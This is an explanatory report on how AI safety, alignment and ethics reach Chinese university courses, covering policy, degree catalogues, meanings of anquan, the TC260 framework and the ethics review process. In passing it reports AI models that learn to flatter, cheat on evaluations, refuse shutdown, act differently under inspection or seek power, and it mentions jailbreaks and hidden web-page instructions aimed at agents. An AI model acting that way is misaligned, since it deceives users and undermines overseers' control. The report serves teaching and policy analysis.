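# AI safety and alignment teaching at Chinese universities

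## How a course comes to be taught at a Chinese university

Universities in mainland China teach about artificial intelligence (AI) safety in technical courses on training and testing models, courses in cybersecurity degrees, ethics lectures, and introductory AI courses for students of every major. For each of these, the Communist Party and the State Council (the central government's cabinet) first set a goal. The Ministry of Education, advised by committees of academics, decides which degrees exist and their minimum content. A university then lists the courses students must pass, and a school within it or a single lecturer decides what each course covers.

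The chain applies to all mainland universities, though a few of the rules differ for Sino-foreign universities, which a Chinese and a foreign institution run together. Hong Kong and Macau have their own systems.

### Alignment, AI security and AI ethics

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so a course title that includes it doesn't make clear what the course covers. The content falls into three categories. A hypothetical chatbot that a university sets up to tutor its students can illustrate the differences between them.

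Alignment (对齐) means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and getting evidence that it does. Suppose the developers train the tutor by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's comparisons of its answers. If those people tend to prefer flattering answers, the tutor learns to flatter. The problem comes from what the training rewarded, not from an attack. A course on alignment covers why this happens and how a developer could notice and correct it.

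AI security means protecting AI systems, their data and their users from attack and misuse. For example, a student might upload an essay containing hidden instructions that cause an AI tutor to reveal the whole class's marks.

AI ethics is the study of what is right in building and using AI, including fairness, privacy, responsibility and human control. Its questions include whether a university should let an AI tutor mark exams, and who is responsible for a wrong mark. These questions remain even if the tutor works as its developers intended and nobody hacks it.

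Officials often group the families together. In the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), the ministry and four other central bodies call for better "value alignment, logical reasoning, security, and ethics" in AI models for schools and universities. Chinese policy on AI and education makes it easy to confuse qualities the models should have, like these, with topics students should learn about.

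### Goals from the centre

The usual starting point is the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017. According to Meta-Guide, a website that gives no sources for its account, the plan was for China to keep pace with the leading AI countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council wanted universities to train more graduate students in AI. It also wanted some graduates to master AI from theory through to product and others to apply it in fields such as economics, law and governance. In April 2018 the Ministry of Education followed with an action plan for universities, which called for textbooks and online courses in technical subjects: machine learning, neural networks, computer vision, language processing and knowledge engineering.

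Six dates mark the route from that plan to the present:

- July 2017: the State Council issues the New Generation AI Development Plan.
- January 2018: the Ministry of Education publishes national teaching standards for undergraduate degrees.
- April 2018: the ministry issues its AI action plan for universities.
- 2019: the ministry approves the first 35 universities to offer an undergraduate major named "artificial intelligence".
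- 2024: the ministry begins to update its catalogue of majors every year.
- April 2026: the ministry and its partners issue the "AI + Education" plan, which aims to make AI a foundation course across higher education.

Goals of this kind put pressure on ministries, provinces and university leaders, but they do not themselves add lectures to a timetable. How much they require depends largely on their wording. In the 2026 plan, "efforts shall be made" to turn AI into a common foundation course. This wording sets no number of hours and no penalty for a university that does nothing.

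Universities' own planning offices help circulate the goals. *高校改革与发展参考* (2026), a digest compiled by the Party committee and planning staff of China University of Mining and Technology, opened its 30 June issue with the State Council's new five-year plan for education. A dean who wants money or approval for a new course can cite a line in a document like that.

### The catalogue and the teaching standards

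The Chinese Ministry of Education exercises its strongest control through the catalogue of undergraduate majors. Its 2012 rules for setting up majors, *普通高等学校本科专业设置管理规定*, give each major a six-digit code. The first two digits identify the broad field, the first four the class of majors, and all six the major itself. Artificial intelligence is 080717T, where 08 stands for engineering and 0807 for the electronic information class. The T marks a special major that meets a particular economic or social need. A K would mean that the state controls which universities may offer the degree, as it does for some majors related to national security.

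The catalogue governs names, degree types and admissions. In the explanatory note to its *普通高等学校本科专业目录（2025年）* (2025), the Chinese Ministry of Education describes the catalogue as a basis for admissions, degrees, careers guidance and statistics. The ministry's notice on new majors, *教育部办公厅关于进一步做好普通高等学校本科专业设置工作的通知* (2024), requires universities to admit undergraduates according to the updated list. The entries are names and codes, so they don't show whether AI students are taught anything about alignment.

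A national goal can quickly lead to new majors in the catalogue, though. Chen (2026), in *大学专业调整不是简单的“加减法”*, quotes the outline of the national plan for 2026–2030, which calls for an exceptional push on majors in AI and integrated circuits. The 2026 catalogue lists 883 majors in 92 classes. Its 38 new majors include embodied intelligence, the study of AI in robots and other physical machines. Universities could recruit for the new majors the same year.

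Within this framework, universities have a good deal of freedom. Article 33 of the Higher Education Law, as the National People's Congress (1998) first adopted it, lets them set up and adjust majors on their own in accordance with law. The ministry's 2012 rules gave them more freedom. The Chongqing Human Resources and Social Security Bureau (2012) explained that the rules reduced both the number of approvals and the steps in each.

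The ministry sets requirements for course content through national teaching standards, each of which covers a group of majors. All 92 standards follow one format, according to *China finalises national teaching quality standards for bachelor's degree programmes* (Prest, 2018), a report for the British Council. Each has eight parts, including the knowledge and skills to teach, credit hours, staffing, facilities and an appendix of core modules. The standards include targets as well as minimum requirements, and a university may go beyond them. Prest thought they were aimed mainly at weaker institutions, and he advised British universities with joint programmes in China to check their courses against them.

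The ministry published the standards in 2018, a year before it approved the first AI majors and nearly five years before ChatGPT. Their drafters cannot have had today's AI degree or the alignment of large language models in mind. A university that teaches alignment is therefore adding to the minimum the standards set.

### The committees in between

The teaching steering committees (教学指导委员会), groups of experts for each class of majors, sit between the ministry and the universities. Under the 2024 notice, they normally propose new classes of majors and changes to the majors inside a class, and a separate committee reviews the proposals.

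Teaching steering committees also write guidance. The Chinese Ministry of Education's steering committee for vocational informatization teaching issued *职业院校人工智能应用指引（2026版）* (2026), a guide to AI in vocational colleges. One of its eight parts sets out requirements for AI ethics and safety, but the covering notice only asks colleges to use the guide as a reference (参照执行). The guide does not apply to ordinary universities.

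Advice from such a committee can still carry weight, because the committee also helps decide which programmes receive national recognition. In 2019 the Chinese Ministry of Education planned to name about 10,000 undergraduate programmes as "first-class" at national level and as many again at provincial level. Under the notice that launched the scheme, *教育部办公厅关于实施一流本科专业建设“双万计划”的通知* (2019), the steering committees recommend which programmes get the national title. A department that wants the title therefore has a reason to follow the committee's suggestions even where no rule requires it.

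### The training plan and the syllabus

Students must follow the training plan (培养方案), the university's official list of courses and credits for a degree. Under Article 34 of the Higher Education Law, universities set their own teaching programmes. Under the same law, an academic committee deliberates on majors and teaching plans, the president runs teaching, and in state universities the president works under the leadership of the Party committee.

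Training plans differ a lot because each university builds on what it already has. *人工智能专业 2025级本科培养方案* (2026) is the plan for an AI degree that China University of Petroleum-Beijing at Karamay, in Xinjiang's oil region, opened in 2024. The degree combines AI with petroleum engineering and geology. The plan sets four aims for graduates, one of which is to follow engineering ethics and professional norms, and breaks them down into graduation requirements with numbered indicators. Such an aim is formally binding, but a university could meet it with a whole course on AI ethics or with one lecture on professional conduct.

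New requirements also take effect slowly. Peking University's *本科生选课手册* (2023), its course-selection handbook, applies the general-education rules of the revised training plans only to students who entered in 2020 or later, and earlier cohorts finish under the old rules. If other universities do the same, the first students required to take a compulsory course added this year will graduate in about four years.

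A lecturer's freedom within a course depends on the kind of course. Military theory, which every Peking University student must take, is at the restrictive end. The ministry and a department of the Central Military Commission wrote a national outline for it in 2019. The university's version fixes five chapters and the hours for each, and a closed-book exam counts for 80% of the mark. By contrast, a lecturer who offers a technical elective usually chooses the topics, readings and assignments, subject to the school's approval.

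Textbooks are a partial exception to that freedom. The Ministry of Education's 2019 rules on university textbooks, *普通高等学校教材管理办法*, require all of them to embody the will of the Party and the state. The state controls the writing, review and use of the key textbooks in the national Marxist-theory project. A machine-learning lecturer can choose a textbook, but under supervision shared by the ministry, the provinces and the universities. Peking University, for example, has an office that manages the choice of textbooks.

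AI safety can therefore enter a degree from the top or through an individual lecturer. A change from the top is slow and worded in general terms, but it reaches every student. A lecturer interested in alignment can start an elective much sooner, for perhaps thirty students.

### Required courses, electives and credits

A required course (必修) is one that every student on the plan must pass. At Peking University, these include 19 credits of political courses and the core courses of the major. For a restricted elective (限选), students must choose from a set list. For example, every Peking University student who entered in 2021 or later must take at least one of 49 listed courses, most of them on the history and politics of modern China. A free elective (任选) is one that students may choose to take but can graduate without.

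The label also affects who gets a seat. When Peking University students bid for places in the first round, the system ranks them by the formula

A = T × M × P + N

T is 100 if the lecturer accepts the student, 0 if the lecturer refuses and 1 if the lecturer expresses no view. M is 100 for a course in the student's major and 1 for any other. P is the number of points the student bids, out of 99 for all courses, and N adds half a point for students in their final year. If an oversubscribed AI safety course belongs to the computer science major, a computer science student who bids 10 points scores 1,000. A philosophy student who bids all 99 scores 99 and will probably not get a place unless the lecturer accepts them, which would raise the score to 9,900. Departments open some places to students from outside the department in a later round.

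A course's credits indicate how much class time it gets, usually 16 to 18 hours per credit, and Peking University's figures fit this rule. Military theory has 36 hours for 2 credits, or 18 per credit. The autumn 2023 term had 16 teaching weeks before exams, so a 3-credit course that meets for three hours a week has 16 hours per credit. Exceptions include sports courses, which give 1 credit for two hours a week, and some political courses, which count an hour of reading as an hour of class.

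A class hour there lasts 50 minutes, so a 2-credit elective on AI ethics would take about 27 to 30 clock hours. Students normally take 14 to 25 credits a term.

### What an outsider can see

The national documents and some training plans are public, but syllabi are much harder to get. Peking University's handbook lists courses by name, number and credits, but students have to log in to the campus portal to read the descriptions. Public sources therefore contain more information about what the state wants than about what lecturers do.

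A course's appearance on a list is weak evidence that it is even being offered. Of the 49 courses on Peking University's restricted list, the handbook marks only 21 as running that term, and it says the course-selection system takes precedence. A list alone can't show whether the gap between listed and running courses is smaller or larger in a fast-moving field like AI.

A course can also cover alignment without naming it in the title. A lecturer may spend two weeks on RLHF and its failures in a course called "Natural Language Processing", and no catalogue will show it. A dated syllabus that lists weekly topics is better evidence of what a course covers than its title, and slides, assignments or recordings are better still. A press release about a new course shows only that the university has announced it.

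## What anquan means in policy and in course titles

A course called 人工智能安全 ("AI *anquan*") could teach how a few altered pixels make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, how companies filter a chatbot's output, why the state sees foreign models as a threat, or how people could lose control of a very capable system. These are all ordinary uses of *anquan*, and they came into AI from different fields.

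### Where the senses come from

The use of *anquan* to mean protection against attackers comes from cybersecurity engineering, where engineers assume an adversary and ask what that adversary could steal, alter or shut down. The Chinese degree in cyberspace security (网络空间安全) has *anquan* in its name, so a lecturer in that program who starts a course on attacks against AI models can call it 人工智能安全 without having alignment in mind.

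Protection from accidents is the subject of safety engineering (安全工程), a separate Chinese major that deals with places like mines and chemical plants. Engineers look for ways a machine can fail, whether or not an adversary is involved, then estimate the harm and add safeguards. Alignment is closer to this tradition than to cybersecurity, although some AI models, unlike a valve, behave differently when they are being inspected.

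The use of anquan to mean the security of the state and of ideology comes from the "holistic national security" doctrine (总体国家安全观), which Xi Jinping set out in April 2014. The doctrine makes the security of the people the aim and political security the foundation, and it extends the term beyond armies and borders to the economy, culture, technology and information. A fake video of an official can therefore be a security matter, much as a hacked power grid is. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, applied the doctrine to AI in a magazine article in September 2026. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* quotes his warning that hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which he called a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security.

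Controllability (可控) usually appears beside *anquan* in a policy slogan whose wording varies. In English translation, the "AI + Education" plan from the Chinese Ministry of Education and its partners calls for the "security, trustworthiness, and controllability" of AI applications. A report by the state broadcaster 央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), uses 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable").

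One of the two meanings of *anquan* is human control. A Chinese government policy of May 2026 on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, names "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the policy requires developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that it says users should keep the final decision.

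The other meaning is independence from foreign technology, often in the longer phrase 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"). This concern also appears in AI *anquan* policy. According to the Korean OhmyNews commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, China's newest AI safety framework lists supply cut-offs from other countries' export controls among the risks inherent in AI.

A system can be controllable in one sense and not the other. If a university's AI tutor runs on an American company's model, staff can switch it off and correct its answers, but the company could withdraw the service. Moving the tutor to a Chinese model on Chinese chips would end that dependence, but it wouldn't help staff notice when the tutor flatters students. A lecture on domestic chips or on shutting down agents could have "controllability" in its title.

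### How translators handle the word

The English version of the "AI + Education" plan comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The translator explains in a note that 安全 is rendered as "safety", "security" or both, depending on the passage. The translation uses "campus safety" in the passage on early-warning systems, "security" in the passage on models for schools, and "safety and security assurance" in the passage on support systems. Without the note, an English reader could not tell that these terms translate the same Chinese word.

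The Chinese Ministry of Education and its partners use *anquan* broadly in the plan's item on a "security barrier". The item covers the usual security concerns of protecting algorithms, data and infrastructure, but also includes a review to ensure that models generate "positive, healthy" content, and measures against cheating, leaks of private information and exam-oriented "rat races".

The same problem affects the title of the main Chinese policy document on AI risk. TC260, the national technical committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the document and calls it the "AI Safety Governance Framework" in English. The law firm Haynes Boone uses "security" instead in its summary, *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing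 on AI, uses "safety/security", which is clumsy but loses the least meaning.

Sometimes neither "safety" nor "security" fits every use of *anquan* in a single sentence. The chapter on principles in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with a commitment to a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" view of *anquan*, a phrase Chinese diplomats use about relations between states. The same sentence then refers to the *anquan* risks of AI. A university web editor translating a course title has to choose between the two words with less context, so a course listed in English as "AI Safety" may well be about cybersecurity.

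### The TC260 framework from 2024 to 2026

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, released on 9 September 2024, separated risks inherent in the technology from risks in its application. According to a consultancy's summary, Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*, the inherent risks included bias, poor interpretability, weak robustness, tampering and adversarial attacks. The first three can occur without anyone meaning harm, but tampering and adversarial attacks require someone who does. TC260 sorted risks by where they arise, so its categories don't match the English distinction between safety and security, which depends on intent.

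Version 1.0 also covered loss of control. In that passage, according to Enikos's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη εκτός ελέγχου* (2026), a Greek summary of Reuters reporting, TC260 could not rule out that a future AI would acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It kept the structure and added principles for grading risks by severity, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, an update from SESEC, a European standards project in China. The new version was also more specific about misuse. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to a new warning that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. They found the remedy unsatisfying because TC260 proposed only to strengthen the assessment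 of how security flaws spread from open-source models. TC260 also added a discussion of falling demand for traditional labour, so by 2025 *anquan* risks included unemployment.

Enikos reports that version 2.0 expanded its discussion of loss of control to include the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence beyond what anyone had predicted. It also introduced a principle of "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". In an interpretation that later appeared on the cyberspace regulator's website, experts said this principle was meant for risks that could threaten human survival.

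Version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, keeps that principle but has a more urgent preface. In 2024, TC260 wrote about what a future system might do. It now writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems. The preface also calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

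Most of the new material is more practical. A nine-page appendix covers how to manage AI agents. According to OhmyNews, each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves high-risk operations, and operators revoke the agent's credentials when they retire it. These are standard methods for managing staff accounts on a computer network, and TC260 now applies them to keeping people in control of AI. The same document covers both models that cheated on evaluations and refused shutdown commands, and cognitive warfare and threats to ideological security.

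Loss of control still takes up only a small share of the framework's pages. The Chinese text of version 3.0 has about three pages on inherent risks, six on risks in application and two on secondary risks to society. The framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told Chinese state television that regulators may use it as a benchmark, in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). It does not require universities to teach anything, though a lecturer could use its risk categories as a list of topics for a course, which would then range from adversarial attacks to job losses.

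### Sorting three documents by sense

Three documents from 2026 show how much the topics labelled AI *anquan* can differ. Two come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which the research group Concordia AI describes in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, is a set of tests for AI models, and *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) is a research report on governance. The third is Chen Yixin's article on six risks of AI.

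| Sense | CAICT's benchmark | CAICT's report | Chen's article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and misuse | Adversarial tests; misuse in dangerous fields | Jailbreaks; black-market tools | Automated cyberattacks |
| Accident and error | Use in energy, finance and transport | Hallucinations | Careless leaks through foreign AI products |
| State, society and ideology | Content tests, in part | Floods of low-quality AI content | Political rumours; strain on governance; AI in war |
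| Human control | Deception; loss of control | "Value alignment lapses" | None of the six risks |
| Foreign dependence | Not a test category | Not a main theme in Ding's summary | Technology controls and monopolies |

Some topics are hard to classify. A course description that says only "content *anquan*" could refer to testing for bomb-making instructions, racial abuse or banned political opinions. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, is an attack by a user, but it is also evidence that training did not make the model behave as its developers intended. A lecturer on either AI security or alignment could therefore reasonably treat it as part of their subject.

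The two CAICT documents overlap a good deal, and a course based on either would at least introduce students to alignment. A course based on Chen's article would be about national security, even though its title also contains 人工智能安全.

### Two misreadings

In Chinese AI policy, *anquan* covers more than cybersecurity and censorship, though foreign readers may assume that *anquan* teaching is limited to those subjects. TC260, a cybersecurity committee, has written about AI seeking power since 2024, and CAICT now has test categories for deception and loss of control. In the preface to its report, CAICT also distinguishes AI *anquan* from traditional network and data security, saying that AI's risks take more varied forms, defences are still exploratory and testing is harder. The foreign assumption has some basis, since TC260 launches its framework during a national cybersecurity week, and Sheehan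 and Singer describe the Communist Party's focus on "information content" as unwavering.

It is less clear how much attention these topics get in practice. ChinAI notes that CAICT's first benchmark, from April 2024, already covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The results CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, according to *AI Safety in China*, and the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. An earlier issue of *AI Safety in China* reports that a state-affiliated think tank acknowledges the risk of losing control of human-level AI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority, because it considers the risk unlikely in the near term. A lecturer with the same priorities would mention loss of control but spend most of the term on other topics.

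People who work on alignment can make the opposite mistake of counting every *anquan* course as an alignment course. The Chinese response to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in early 2026, shows that *anquan* can cover much besides alignment. According to *AI Safety in China*, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned of hidden instructions in web pages, malicious plugins, known vulnerabilities and misinterpretation of what the user wants. Only the last is close to alignment. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (安全养殖手册), which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. All of this was *anquan* advice about an AI agent, but someone could follow nearly all of it without learning how developers train a model to pursue the right goal.

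The words around *anquan* in a course description help show which sense the lecturer means. 对抗 (adversarial) and 攻防 (attack and defence) point to cybersecurity, and 意识形态 (ideology) points to state security. 对齐 (alignment) or 失控 (loss of control) suggests that at least one class covers whether people can direct the system. 可控 (controllable) is ambiguous, because it could appear as easily in a lecture on replacing foreign chips as in one on stopping a rogue agent.

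## Official AI ethics norms and how they reach the classroom

Lecturers in China can choose among five official texts on AI ethics, issued between 2019 and 2026. The oldest is a short list of principles with no legal force. The newest sets out who must approve certain AI projects before work starts, and it names universities among the bodies responsible. This shift in emphasis from stating values to checking projects changes what there is to teach, because a lecturer can explain a list of principles in an hour, but students need practice to write a good application for ethics review.

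### From principles to procedure

The National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee published eight governance principles on 17 June 2019. The Ministry of Science and Technology had established the committee, according to a post by the US think tank New America (*Translation*, 2019). DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) renders the principles as harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance.

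The principles mention education in only half a line, where the principle on inclusivity calls for more AI education and popular science to narrow the digital divide. This concerns access to AI, not teaching ethics to developers. The last principle is more useful to a lecturer interested in alignment because it calls for continued research into the risks of more advanced AI.

The same committee issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence on 25 September 2021. Article 3 contains six basic norms:

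- **Advance human welfare** (增进人类福祉): put people first and give priority to the public interest.
- **Promote fairness and justice** (促进公平公正): share the benefits of AI and offer alternatives to vulnerable groups.
- **Protect privacy and security** (保护隐私安全): handle personal information lawfully and with informed consent.
- **Ensure controllability and trustworthiness** (确保可控可信): let people refuse an AI service, leave an interaction or stop a system at any time, and keep AI under human control.
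- **Strengthen accountability** (强化责任担当): treat humans as ultimately responsible.
- **Improve ethics literacy** (提升伦理素养): learn and spread knowledge of AI ethics, and neither underestimate nor exaggerate the risks.

In the norms, controllability means human control, not independence from foreign technology. Another 18 norms cover people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. These apply to individuals as well as organisations, so a student who trains a model is covered by the development norms, and one who asks a chatbot for help with an essay is covered by the usage norms. The sixth basic norm makes learning about ethics a duty for everyone but doesn't specify a course or number of hours. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes that the document has no enforcement mechanism or penalties. Universities may write their own more detailed norms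 under Article 24.

In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on the ethics of science and technology as a whole. These opinions have more political weight than an expert committee's norms, although CSET's translation, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), notes that the draft had a more authoritative title, "Guiding Opinions".

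The 2022 opinions go further on education than the earlier texts. They call for ethics education to be "an important part" of undergraduate and graduate study in relevant disciplines, but only encourage universities to offer courses in it. A computer science department could plausibly comply by adding a few lectures to an existing course. Those lectures need not be about AI, since the opinions also cover medicine and the life sciences.

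In 2023, China's Ministry of Science and Technology, Ministry of Education and eight other bodies issued trial measures that turned the opinions into a procedure for ethics review. The measures took effect on 1 December that year. A university must set up an ethics committee if its research in a field such as AI touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members and must include both men and women, scientists, specialists in fields such as ethics and law, and people from outside the university. Its duties include training researchers in ethics.

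The 2023 measures also list breaches, such as starting a project without approval or exceeding what the committee approved. The penalties come from other laws and regulations. Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China #4* that the system could become an important tool for AI safety, depending on how strictly officials enforced it.

The AI-specific measures are dated 20 March 2026, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments published them in early April. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "trial guideline", but the Chinese title uses 办法 (measures), the same term as in 2023, and the text contains duties as well as encouragement.

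Under China's new AI ethics review measures, a university with no ethically sensitive AI research can probably still manage without its own ethics committee. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes a full translation, interprets the measures as requiring a committee at every university that develops AI. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) notes that the final version dropped the draft's phrase "where conditions permit". But Article 9 still refers back to the 2023 rule, which limits the duty to ethically sensitive research, and Article 12 sends applicants without a committee to an outside service centre.

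Article 8 of the 2026 measures promises support for training and for building "curriculum systems" in AI ethics. In April 2026, a question-and-answer guide in the trade newspaper 中国电子报 listed AI ethics courses and careers last among five kinds of support. None of the five documents requires any student to take an AI ethics course.

### Four routes into teaching

The measures provide the firmest basis for research ethics training. Universities must regularly train their staff in research ethics, and an application for review must state what ethics training the project's participants have had. The 2023 rule on regular training does not mention students, but graduate students who work on a project are participants, so their supervisor has a practical reason to send the whole group to training even if no degree regulation requires it.

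The training may contain little about AI. *负责任研究行为规范指引（2023）*, which the science ministry's supervision department (科技部监督司) issued for reference, covers choosing a research topic, managing data, citation, authorship and publication. Graduate students could study plagiarism at length in a course based on it and still learn almost nothing about how AI models fail.

Some institutions only circulate the rules. *清风物语* (2026), a bulletin on clean conduct at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics, reprinted all 37 articles of the 2026 measures under the heading "research integrity", with no explanation of when a project needs review. The measures follow a holiday warning about banquets at public expense and a report on officials whose drunken colleague delayed a flight. Many graduate students of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences do their research at institutes like this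 one.

Sun Yat-sen University, in Guangzhou, has the 2021 norms on its research website. Their page numbers continue from those of the expert committee's 2019 principles (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, 2019) and end at 303, so both texts seem to belong to one large compilation for researchers. Having the norms on the website makes them easy to find, but it is weak evidence that anyone teaches them.

Ethics committees are a second way for these norms to reach students, who can learn from having their plans questioned. This works best if the members understand AI. *The History and Functions of Science and Technology Ethics Committees* (Huang, 2024) traces such committees to medicine and the life sciences, from which they spread to other fields. A committee with that background may be less sure what to ask about training data than about a blood sample. To address this, the 2026 measures require members with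 expertise in AI technology and its applications, as well as in ethics and law. A university that lacks such experts can commission a service centre, which may also provide training.

Textbooks and assessment are the other two routes, and the five documents mention neither. A textbook chapter could easily follow the structure of the 2021 norms, which divide duties among managers, developers, suppliers and users. A lecturer could also set an exam question or project on the norms, or use them for the political and moral teaching that every course is meant to include.

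In the AI degree at China University of Petroleum-Beijing at Karamay, an assignment on the AI norms could serve as evidence that a student meets the training plan's aim on engineering ethics. The aim is worded broadly enough that an essay on pipeline safety could serve equally well.

### A student builds an emotional chatbot

Suppose a master's student wants to build a chatbot that comforts lonely students. She plans to ask classmates for their chats with friends, train an existing language model further on those chats, and have 30 volunteers talk to the chatbot for a month.

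Her project needs review under CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), the English version of the 2023 rules, because it uses personal information and tests a system on people. Testing on people would still require review even if she replaced the chat histories with an anonymous public dataset. The measures contain no exemption for student work. The "person in charge" of the project, probably her supervisor, must apply, and she should not collect any conversations before the committee approves the plan.

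The committee can then assign a simplified review to at least two members if the risks are no greater than those of daily life. Conversations about loneliness may include accounts of illness, family conflict or suicidal thoughts, so a cautious committee would hold a full meeting with at least five members present.

The committee also has to decide whether the project needs a further review by outside experts. The official list includes "human–machine integration systems" (人机融合系统) with a strong effect on behaviour, emotions or health. A chatbot for lonely people aims to affect emotions, but "integration" could mean something closer to a brain implant or a wearable device. Concordia AI found some categories on the 2023 list unclear, and the 2026 list keeps nearly the same wording for this one. If the committee thinks the chatbot qualifies, the university must apply to the responsible ministry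 or the province, depending on who runs the university.

The choice affects a student's timetable. The committee normally has 30 days to decide and the outside experts have another 30, so she could wait 60 days, more than half of a 16-week term, before collecting any conversations.

Her application must describe the algorithm, the source of the data, the intended users, the tests, the risks and an emergency plan. It must also include a consent form, the participants' training records and a signed commitment to follow ethics rules. Article 15 of the 2026 measures lists six areas for the committee to examine. The weaknesses and changes in the table are examples of what the committee might find in her first plan.

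| Area of review | Weakness in the first plan | Change to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | She has not compared the possible benefit with the harm to a distressed user | Start with a small trial, and exclude people in crisis |
| Fairness and justice | All the conversations come from computer science students | Recruit from several departments and compare results between groups |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | The chatbot carries on as usual when someone mentions suicide | Add a stop button, monitoring and a way to reach a human counsellor |
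| Transparency and explainability | Volunteers don't know how the chatbot works or what it can't do | Explain its purpose, workings and risks before they start |
| Accountability and traceability | Nobody can tell which data went into which version | Log each version and name the person responsible |
| Privacy protection | Classmates hand over messages that their friends wrote | Get consent from both sides, remove names and restrict access |

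Privacy would probably require the largest change. A classmate can agree to share her own messages, but she can't consent for the friend who wrote the rest of the conversation. Asking both people for consent will shrink the dataset, so the student may do better to recruit pairs of volunteers to write new conversations for the project.

If a volunteer withdraws consent after training, the student can delete the file, but the model may still have learned from it. She could set a withdrawal deadline that falls before training begins, or promise to retrain without the withdrawn data, which is only realistic for a small model. Either way, the consent form has to explain the limit on withdrawal.

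Two of the requirements conflict here, because detailed logs help the committee trace a harmful answer to its cause but also preserve the private conversations that the student is supposed to protect. She might log the model version and a coded identifier for each conversation, and store the key linking codes to people separately. The measures leave her and the committee to decide how to balance the two requirements.

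The six areas don't directly cover what the chatbot's training rewards. If she trains it on volunteers' ratings, it could learn to flatter, like the AI tutor, or to keep a lonely user talking instead of encouraging them to see friends. This alignment problem could remain even if the stop button works and the consent forms are excellent. A committee member who understands RLHF could raise it, since the application must explain how the algorithm works. Officials are also concerned about emotional dependence. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), a report on trials of the review system in selected provinces, calls it an increasingly prominent risk.

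The committee would probably send back a plan with all these weaknesses. The English translation by Geopolitechs calls the middle outcome "approval after modification", but the Chinese text, 修改后再审, means that the committee reviews the plan again after the changes. The student could appeal within three working days. After approval, the committee would normally check the project at least once every 12 months, or every six months if it is on the expert list. The person in charge would have to report any change in the risks.

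Opening the chatbot to the public would be such a change, and could also make it subject to the rules China has applied since 15 July 2026 to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction". Concordia AI explains that these rules ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors. Some first-year university students are still 17, so a student who released a "virtual boyfriend" on campus would need to check users' ages.

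### Memorising the norms or using them

The six basic norms from 2021 are easy to test as a list and quick to mark, because each is six Chinese characters long and begins with a verb. A student could get full marks for writing 确保可控可信 ("ensure controllability and trustworthiness") without knowing how to stop a model or how to test whether it will stop. The norms also give little help when they conflict, as accountability and privacy do in the chatbot project, so a course that teaches only the list leaves out the hardest part of the subject.

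There is still a good case for a shared official text. A lecturer who wants time for ethics in a crowded degree can cite the 2022 opinions, which carry more weight with a dean than the lecturer's own interest in the subject. The review measures also give engineers practical tasks. *人工智能时代的科技伦理*, a commentary on the draft AI measures in the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News* (2025), makes a version of this argument. It describes how committees, training and risk assessment build ethics into an organisation, while checks on data, design and operation build it into the system.

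According to the commentary, the draft listed five areas of review, and privacy was not one of them. The final version has six, including privacy and human well-being. Memorising the draft's list would already leave a student out of date, but practice in finding the risks in a real project would probably have led them to consider privacy anyway.

I find the case for the official texts stronger for the review measures than for the norms, but students can learn either by rote, copying a model consent form as easily as they recite six principles. Much depends on the assignment. A lecturer could hand out the chatbot student's first plan, ask the class to decide whether it needs expert review, and have them rewrite it for the committee. Students would need to know the rules, but they would also have to decide how much to log, whose consent to seek and what behaviour the training should reward.

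## Ideological and political education in AI courses

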